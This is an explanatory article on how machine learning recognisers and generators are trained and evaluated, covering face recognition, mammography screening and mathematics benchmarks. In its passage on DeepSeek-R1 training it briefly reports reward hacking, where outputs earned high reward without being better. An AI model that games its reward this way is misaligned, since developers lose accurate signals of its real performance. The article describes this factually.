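# Machine Learning Systems That Recognise and Generate: What They Can Do and How They Fail

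## What do recognition systems and generators have in common?

Recognition systems and generators both use machine learning, which means building software from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Recognition systems take an input and return a label, score, mask or measurement. For example, a face recogniser returns a match score for two photographs, and a medical image reader may outline a suspected tumour on a scan. Generators, such as chatbots and image generators, produce new text, images, video or other data, usually in response to a prompt. Engineers build both in largely the same way, by fitting a large adjustable function to a large body of examples, although the products have little in common for users.

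### Fitting a function to examples

To a computer, a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces telling cats from dogs as the problem of finding a good map from these 30,000 numbers to a 0 or a 1. Nobody can write that map down directly, so engineers choose a general form for it with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and use examples to set their values. Fitting a straight line to a set of points works the same way, with two parameters, the slope and the intercept.

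For photographs, text and sound, the general form is now a neural network. It consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, two layers would be equivalent to one, as Hanada shows in a few lines of algebra. A single unit cannot compute "one or the other but not both" of two inputs, but three nonlinear units in two layers can.

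Training also needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that grows as the function's outputs depart from the right answers in the examples, and gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. For every parameter θ, the computer works out how steeply the loss rises or falls as θ changes, and moves θ a small step downhill:

new θ = old θ − learning rate × slope of the loss at old θ

Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)² and θ starts at 5. The loss is 4 and the slope is 4, so a learning rate of 0.1 takes θ to 4.6 and the loss to 2.56. Further steps bring θ closer to 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of parameters at once in this way. Its loss has many separate valleys, so the procedure is only guaranteed to reach a nearby low point, which may not be the lowest. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples. This takes less computation than using them all, and Hanada notes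 that it also makes the network less likely to fit accidental patterns.

A function with enough parameters could store the answer to every training example. Engineers therefore hold back part of the data, the test set, to measure how well the function performs on examples it was not trained on. Researchers call good performance on such examples generalisation. Engineers also keep a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between designs. If they used the test set to choose, the selection would inflate the chosen design's test score.

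### An image classifier, a language model and a diffusion model

An image classifier returns a probability for each label. Suppose its raw scores for a photograph are 2.08 for dog, 0 for cat and 0 for horse. Taking the exponential of each gives about 8, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example with one right answer is

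loss = −ln(probability given to the right answer)

If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 of showing a dog and 0.1 of showing a cat, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, when the photograph shows a dog. When it shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, about ten times as much. A probability of zero on the right answer would make the loss infinite, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes minimising the average loss over the training set as the standard way to train a classifier.

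The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood, an older statistical method that chooses the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. Hanada shows that for a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20, this method gives a heads probability of 0.85. Probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum is easy to optimise by gradient descent.

A language model is a classifier of a peculiar sort. Its input is a stretch of text and its labels are tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up its vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", it returns a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is again cross-entropy, and no person has to label anything, because the text itself contains the next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

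p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a passage, the passage has probability 0.04 and a total loss of about 3.2. To generate text, the software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training loop its now familiar form. The computer takes a training image x, picks a noise level at random, draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

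noisy image = a·x + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise, ε. Training uses gradient steps to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the software subtracts part of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. If the network also receives a caption or a label, the result can follow a prompt.

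Squared error and cross-entropy are both connected to maximum likelihood. Hanada shows that minimising squared error is maximum likelihood estimation if the errors follow the bell curve. The link is slightly looser for diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives the denoising loss from an upper bound on −ln p(image), with the terms of the bound reweighted, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) counts diffusion models as likelihood-based for the same reason. All three systems therefore adjust their parameters to make the training data more probable, exactly or approximately. The classifier makes the labels more probable given the images, and the generators make the text or images themselves more probable.

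### From a generator to a classifier

A classifier of the ordinary kind estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. Researchers call it discriminative. A generator trained with labels estimates the reverse, p(x | y): how probable this particular photograph is among photographs of dogs. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the label is, and p(x) is the same for every label, so it does not affect the comparison. Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "cat", and a model makes a photograph four times as probable under "dog" as under "cat". If dogs and cats are equally common, the probability of "dog" is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If cats are four times as common as dogs, the two factors cancel and the probability is 0.5.

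A model of the inputs in each class can be used as a classifier, called a generative classifier, without further training. Li and colleagues built such classifiers from modern generators. For images, they added noise to a picture, had a diffusion model predict that noise under each candidate label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they placed a token for the label at the start of the passage and chose the label under which the passage was most probable. On five benchmarks, these classifiers beat discriminative ones when the test data differed from the training data. A discriminative classifier can't be turned into a generator in the same way, because the probability of "dog" given a photograph is not enough to produce a photograph of a dog.

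### The data behind the fit

What a system learns from examples depends on which examples it sees and how often. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different examples appear in the system's training data. A new case is in-distribution if it is drawn from those same probabilities and out-of-distribution if it is drawn from different ones. In one benchmark that Li and colleagues used, the training slides of tissue came from three hospitals. A new slide from one of those hospitals is in-distribution, while a slide from a fourth hospital that stains tissue differently is out-of-distribution. The difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift.

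Developers of large systems usually train in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to a broad body of data, such as text gathered from the web. Post-training then shapes its behaviour so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and answers in a useful format. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, represents a foundation model's training distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources and adds that the mixture is usually opaque. Outsiders therefore mostly have to guess whether an input to a chatbot is in-distribution, whereas anyone can check this for a slide given to a tissue classifier trained on data from three named hospitals.

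### Where recognition and generation part

The cat-and-dog classifier has two possible outputs, while a language model generating 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰. No dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of that many outputs, and a generator has to assemble its output from many small predictions. In a language model, each prediction takes the earlier ones as input, so a wrong token near the start can affect every token after it.

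Recognition usually has one right answer, at least in principle. A slide either contains tumour cells or does not, even if two pathologists disagree about it, whereas a request for a picture of a harbour at dusk has countless good answers. Similarly, when a diffusion model is trained, a noisy image could have come from many clean ones, and Lai and colleagues show that the best possible prediction is the average of the noise over all of them. But some requests to generators also have one right answer, such as a sum typed into a chatbot, and this matters a good deal for how developers train chatbots.

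Evaluators also find errors differently in the two kinds of system. For a recognition system, they can count the outputs that do not match the labels on test images. An open-ended picture or essay has no single correct answer, so they rely on statistics of the output or on someone's judgement, neither of which has to agree with the loss. Ho and colleagues trained their network once on the full bound on −ln p(image) and once on a simplified version. The full bound gave slightly better probabilities, but the simplified loss gave far better pictures. Its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 3.17, against 13.51 for the full bound (lower is better). The 3.17 came from a comparison with training images, and the distance from held-out test images was 5.24. For language models, Zhao treats the scoring rule as part of the test distribution, because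 exact matching, human raters and a second language model acting as judge give high scores for different things. In ordinary use, the output may go straight to a reader who does not already know the answer, with no evaluator to check it.

### Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools

Training no longer consists only of fitting a fixed dataset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, attributes the system to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and has its parameters adjusted to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Chatbot developers first based the reward on human preferences. People compared answers, and a second model learned to predict their choices. *Deep Reinforcement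 Learning* (2026) connects reinforcement learning's central role in the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026 with tasks whose outcomes a program can check. The field calls training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the term used in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the steps. The company's researchers started from a pretrained language model and sampled 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known one; for code, it ran the answer against test cases. Each answer then received a weight, the advantage:

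advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the basic gradient as the gradient of each token's log-probability multiplied by the advantage. If human text replaces the model's own answers and every advantage is set to 1, this becomes next-token training. Both methods use gradient descent on a parameterised function, but they differ in where the examples come from and how they are weighted.

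On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The answers also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and included passages where the model checked its work or started again, although the reward depended only on the final result and the format. In practice, "reasoning" in such systems is text that the model generates before its answer. Since each token becomes input for the next, the model can use the intermediate steps to work out the answer.

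How much ability the reward adds is in dispute. According to *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way do better than the pretrained models they started from when each has one attempt at a problem, but that the pretrained models match or overtake them when each has many attempts. On this interpretation, the training mostly makes the model produce more often the correct solutions that the pretrained model could already produce occasionally. The jump from 15.6% is consistent with this, because a model that is right 15.6% of the time can already produce some correct solutions.

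The method also works only where answers can be checked. *SARL* (2026) describes a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous and no program can supply the reward. DeepSeek-AI ran into the same limit. Its first model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at writing and general questions. For the released version, the researchers added conversational examples and a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of compared answers. They used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which outputs get a high reward without being better.

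Leading systems of 2026 also use tools, which are programs outside the network, such as search engines, code interpreters and web browsers. The model generates a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Early versions relied on prompting alone. *Learning to Use Tools* reports that more recent work uses reinforcement learning to train models to make these requests. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra has the best results to date on computer use and browsing. Such scores measure the network together with its tools and the amount of reasoning it is allowed, and the same network may do much worse without a browser.

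## Why does learning from examples work on new cases?

Training lowers a system's loss on examples it has already seen, but its users need it to work on new ones. The basic mathematical guarantee linking the two assumes that the training examples and the new cases come independently from one distribution. Under that assumption, as the number of examples grows, the share that a fixed rule gets wrong approaches its true error, the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution. The practical question is how far apart the two shares can be for a given number of examples.

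### A bound on the gap

Suppose someone fixes a single rule in advance and tries it on n examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability that the measured error is off by ε or more:

probability of a gap of at least ε ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. This is the situation of a test set that engineers use once. Training is harder to analyse, because the computer chooses the rule after seeing the examples, and among many candidates some will fit by luck. Zhao handles this by adding up the probabilities of a misleading result over all M candidate rules, which multiplies the right-hand side by M. Setting the total equal to δ, the accepted risk of failure, and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all M rules at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

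gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, ln M is 69.3 and the gap is at most √(73.0/20,000), or about 6 percentage points. This limit is small even with about 10³⁰ rules because it depends on M only through its logarithm. If the chosen rule makes no mistakes on the examples, a sharper version of the argument limits its true error to (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.7% here. The formula also covers the misuse of test sets. Engineers who pick the best of 1,000 designs on the same 10,000 test examples have to allow for a gap of 2.3 points, instead of 1.4 for a single design.

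A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has M = 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 11.1 million. The bound is then 2,350 percentage points, which is useless because no gap can exceed 100. Lowering it to 6 points would take about 1.5 billion examples.

Many settings of a network label a given set of examples identically, so theorists count distinct labelings instead of settings. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Zhao derives an upper limit on the VC dimension of networks of simple on-off units. This limit grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, so the resulting bound is still uninformative when parameters far outnumber examples. The number of parameters is also an unreliable guide to flexibility. Rules that take the sign of sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, but their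 VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably chosen points.

### Random labels and double descent

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on a standard image collection after replacing its labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily, but their test error was no better than chance, since there was nothing to learn. The same networks, with the same size, settings and optimiser, did well on new images when trained on the true labels. This rules out the explanation that networks work on new cases because they use only a small part of their flexibility in practice. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if the networks could in effect reach only a small class of rules, their training error on the random labels would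 have been high as well.

Double descent also conflicted with the textbook warning that a model with zero training error would typically do badly on new data. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises as the model starts to fit accidental patterns, and then falls again beyond roughly the size at which it can fit every training example. Belkin and colleagues brought the effect to wide attention in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

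It also occurs in linear models, where the cause is easier to see. Once a model has more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the test error depends on which one the method finds. The usual least-squares solution has the smallest sum of squared parameters. Suppose one example requires the parameters to add up to 2. A model with one parameter must set it to 2, while a model with ten sets each to 0.2, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 0.4. In larger models, the fit is spread across more parameters, and the data constrain each one less.

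These results concern classifiers and similar predictors. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model would generate copies of the training examples if it fitted them perfectly.

### A preference for simple rules

A learning method must prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well, and this preference is called its inductive bias. Suppose a method has to label two unseen images as cat or dog, and all four combinations of true labels are equally likely whatever the training data look like. Any prediction then gets one of the two right on average. More generally, every learning method does equally well when its performance is averaged uniformly over all possible datasets, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A method can beat chance only if its inductive bias suits the data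 people actually have.

Wilson argues for a soft preference, which penalises complicated rules without forbidding them. His running example is a polynomial whose coefficients carry a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on the same coefficient of x. When the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line. With terms up to x¹⁵⁰, it can also fit pure noise perfectly, using the high powers only when the data require them. The polynomial therefore behaves like Zhang and colleagues' networks, though people don't find its behaviour mysterious.

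The same idea leads to a better bound. Before seeing the data, one gives every rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

If every rule has an equal weight of 1/M, the bound contains ln M again. If the weight instead halves with each extra bit needed to describe the rule, the bound depends on the description's length, not on the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a gap of at most about 19 points, even if it has a million parameters. To apply the bound, researchers train a network, compress it and measure the file size. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small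 photographs in ten classes.

This bound correctly guarantees nothing for a network that has memorised random labels. Describing a network that reproduces 10,000 random labels from ten classes almost always takes at least 33,000 bits, which pushes the gap term above 1. Wilson concludes that old theory already accommodates the random-label result, and that deep learning never required a rethinking of generalisation. He argues that larger networks often do better because they are more flexible and, after training, also more compressible, but he calls the reason for the extra compressibility an open question. He still considers deep networks distinctive in other ways, including how efficiently they learn which inputs to treat as similar.

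In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) doubt that such bounds explain much. PAC-Bayes bounds are closely related to Wilson's, but the learner produces a distribution over rules instead of a single rule. For most of these bounds, they prove that the best achievable guarantee depends only on how well rules drawn according to their initial weights do on the training data. To guarantee 1.5% error from 60,000 handwritten digits with one common bound, rules with a training error below 1.65% must have a combined initial weight above 5 × 10⁻¹². Pure guessing reaches such an error with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is far too low. Many published bounds meet the requirement by using part of the data to set the weights. In 13 of 14 such cases, an ordinary held-out test set gave a better guarantee.

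Picard-Weibel and colleagues see promise in the idea of compression, but not in the bound built on it. Their objection does not refute Wilson's narrower claim, since the random-label result is compatible with old theory. It is a stronger objection to the claim that the theory explains generalisation, because the bound takes the measured size of the compressed file as an input and does not explain why training on real photographs should produce a network that compresses well.

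### What the optimiser contributes

Gradient descent can itself favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 2. Every pair with a + 2b = 2 fits. If both parameters start at zero, each step moves b twice as far as a, and gradient descent ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhao shows that the outcome changes if each parameter is written as the square of another. From a small positive start, gradient descent then approaches the non-negative solution with the smallest sum, here a = 0 and b = 1. For a new input (1, 0), the two versions predict 0.4 and 0. Researchers call this preference implicit bias because no term in the loss specifies it.

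To measure how much the optimiser's bias matters, researchers compare gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Under the volume hypothesis, guess-and-check should generalise equally well, because the architecture makes most of the weight settings that fit the data good ones. Wilson accepts this hypothesis, citing experiments by Chiang and colleagues, and considers the optimiser's bias unnecessary for respectable generalisation. But Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that wider networks generalised better under gradient descent, while width made little difference under guess-and-check. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set up the starting weights and the loss.

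Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, because Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples. With a sampling method from statistical physics, they estimated how the weight settings with perfect training accuracy are distributed over test accuracy. For their basic network on handwritten digits, they obtained these test accuracies:

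| Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank in most of their other comparisons too, but at 600 images it was still between 5 and 14 points, which is hard to call secondary. The networks were also small, with weights restricted to +1 or −1, so the result may not carry over to commercial systems. The theoretical evidence is also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that for a simplified model, matrix factorisation, guess-and-check gets worse as the model becomes wider and better as it becomes deeper.

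### Scaling laws and scores on tasks

Developers of large language models can also extrapolate from measurements. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the losses of smaller models, usually a power law. With C for the computation used in training, it may take the form

loss = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is a floor that no amount of computation removes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that E is 1.7, that the removable part of the loss is now 1.0, and that α is 0.1. Ten times the computation multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, and the loss falls from 2.70 to 2.49. The typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 6.7% to 8.3%. Halving the removable part would take about 1,000 times the computation. Zhao cautions that a law of this kind can summarise behaviour without giving a complete account of its cause.

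A lower loss does not determine how well a model will do on a particular task, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability the model gives to these answers rises from 10% to 100%. This lowers the average loss by only 0.0023. The scoring rule can also make a gradual improvement look abrupt. If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, and each token is right independently with the same probability, the score is 11% when that probability is 0.8, 35% when it is 0.9, and 90% when it is 0.99.

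Task scores are therefore erratic. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews tasks on which scores jump suddenly, worsen with scale, or worsen and then recover. It reports that better-chosen metrics remove only some of this irregularity.

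Prediction has improved since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learns to extrapolate a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic curves, and it also worked on families of models that it had not been trained on. The error on a single task can still be much larger than the average, and that task may be the one a developer or regulator cares about.

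*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss tracks capability, even across different architectures and sizes, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Competing developers use different data, so their models may differ in ability even when their losses are equal. Post-training makes pretraining loss a still less reliable guide to ability. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, used reinforcement learning to greatly improve its model's mathematics after the pretraining loss was settled.

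### Rare cases and other distributions

Even a tight bound limits only the average error over the training distribution. Suppose a medical image reader is wrong on 2% of all scans, and 1% of scans show a rare condition. It could be wrong on every one of those scans and still be right on about 99% of the rest. Measuring the error on rare cases separately takes far more data than measuring the average error. A condition that occurs in one scan in 1,000 turns up about ten times among 10,000 test scans, and with ten examples the bound for a single fixed rule allows a gap of 43 percentage points between the measured and true error. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent. Ten scans of one patient carry less information than scans of ten patients, so treating them as ten independent examples overstates the certainty.

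Zhao lists distribution shift among the things these bounds do not address. For the tissue classifier trained on slides from three hospitals, a rule based on the colour of their stain can satisfy the bound as well as one based on the cells. The bound does not limit the error at a fourth hospital, however many slides the first three supply. Any such limit needs a further assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

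## What can these systems do now?

Developers and buyers have to test a system to find out what it can do, because the theory limits only its average error over one distribution. The narrowest claim a test score can support is that the system does well on that test. A broader claim is that it does well in real use, where inputs are less tidy and people act on the outputs. The broadest claim is that it has a general competence, such as recognising people or doing mathematics, that carries over to tasks nobody has tested.

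### Finding one face among twelve million

The most thorough public tests of face recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that runs developers' algorithms on photographs they have not seen. A face recogniser uses a network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then computes a similarity score for two such lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that, during training, the computer adjusts the network to raise the score for two photographs of the same person and lower it for photographs of different people. The network can then compare photographs of people who were not in its training data. Verification compares two photographs, such as a traveller's face and a passport picture. Identification searches for one face in a gallery of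 many.

The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports only matches that score at or above it. A miss occurs when the software fails to report someone who is in the gallery, and a false alarm occurs when it reports a match for someone who is not. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so both rates are needed to judge a system.

In March 2026, the Japanese company NEC (2026) reported an error rate of 0.06% in NIST's search of 12 million people. CIOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing* explains, for the company's 2025 result of 0.07%, that the figure is the miss rate on police mugshots. On that reading, about 6 in 10,000 searches for enrolled people now fail. In an earlier round, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, NIST measured misses at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.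 If the 12 million comparisons in each search were independent, this would allow only about one false match in 4 billion comparisons:

0.003 / 12,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place on the same gallery size. It also claimed more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry on visa and border photographs, but its announcement contains no error rates. Both companies were publicising their own results, although NIST ran the tests.

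Weaker algorithms are also on the market. More than 350 algorithms have entered NIST's verification test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the one ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of genuine matches, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. An algorithm's age also matters. When NIST's Patrick Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match.

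Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, says that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, and the search photograph is free of manipulation and serious quality problems. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Even a search with a full profile photograph from 2014 returned the right portrait first. Searches with some harder pictures failed, and for one of them the portrait was not among the top 50 candidates.

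Children are harder to recognise because their faces change quickly. In a NIST test with a gallery of 1.6 million, one algorithm failed to identify 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had enrolled as young teenagers when it was given photographs taken ten years later. Other algorithms did much better, and accuracy was highest for people who had enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60.

### Differences between groups of people

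A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone, but its error rates at that threshold can differ between groups. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people for members of eight groups, men and women from each of four regions of birth. The search photographs were high quality, and the gallery photographs came from border crossings.

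The false-alarm rate for a group depends on the algorithm and on who is in the gallery. If false matches between groups are rare, it is approximately

false-alarm rate ≈ people of that group in the gallery × false matches per comparison

NIST illustrates this with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If images of two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, and images of two different men once in 10 million, the false-alarm rate is about 20% for women and 0.8% for men, even though the gallery contains fewer women.

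With one real algorithm, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. By the formula, this difference in numbers explains a factor of about 3.4, and the algorithm itself explains the remaining factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Large differences are therefore avoidable, and a buyer needs the figures for the specific algorithm they are considering. The formula does not hold for every product, because some search the gallery without making independent comparisons.

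Across leading face recognition algorithms, NIST finds more false matches for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. Differences in miss rates are much smaller. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that misses depend strongly on photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin, while false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs. One possible cause of the differences in false matches is that the training data contained too few people from some groups. Operators can raise the threshold to limit false matches in the group that has the most, but this increases misses for everyone.

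### Searches in stadiums and police work

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if few of the people checked are in the gallery. Suppose a stadium checks 30,000 visitors against a watchlist at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, and ten of them are on the list. Even if the system recognises all ten, it raises about 90 false alarms, so nine alarms in ten are wrong. At an airport gate, where almost every traveller is in the gallery, the same system would raise hardly any false alarms.

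Police investigations often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, even if their scores are low. If the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong and the false-alarm rate is 100%. The result then depends on the officer who compares the faces and on the other evidence. Photographs from crime scenes can be of far lower quality than mugshots. Grother gives an example in which images of two different people received a high similarity score because one image was only 32 by 24 pixels.

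The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. In one case, software matched Christopher Gatlin to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested him without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. The count can't be used as an error rate because it omits undocumented cases and the total number of searches. The Federation considers accuracy much lower, and harder to measure, on surveillance images than in controlled settings. NEC's 0.06% is therefore good evidence about searches with mugshots but not with surveillance footage.

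### A randomised trial in breast screening

A Swedish trial called MASAI directly measured how well software performs on medical images in real use. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms (breast X-rays) read. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Its developers had trained, validated and tested the software on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

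The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of it. The final results come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and the case counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

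| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers planned to test whether AI support was acceptably close to standard reading, which they defined as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but it did not establish the claim in The ASCO Post's headline that AI support reduces interval cancers. Chance could easily produce the difference between 82 cases with AI support and 93 with standard reading (p = 0.41).

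The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). By the table's figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, consistent with the 29% increase Lund University reports. Yet the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early and others may never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell which.

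AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is a large practical benefit even if the interval cancer rate is unchanged, particularly where radiologists are scarce. But the trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, and at least one radiologist read every examination, so it did not measure how well the software would do alone. The trial also used the software version from 2021 and 2022, so the strongest evidence about real use is several years older than the newest products.

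### Research mathematics

Generators have improved fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

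The two figures come from different versions of the test. Between the two, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors would have lowered the earlier scores, but they cannot explain most of the increase. If a similar share of the Tier 4 problems had errors, a system that could solve all the others would still have scored well over 50%.

The score is strong evidence that the system can solve difficult problems that someone has already stated precisely. It is weaker evidence about research, where a mathematician also has to choose a worthwhile question, notice when it is badly posed and write a proof that others can follow. It provides hardly any evidence about tasks outside mathematics.

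### An uneven profile

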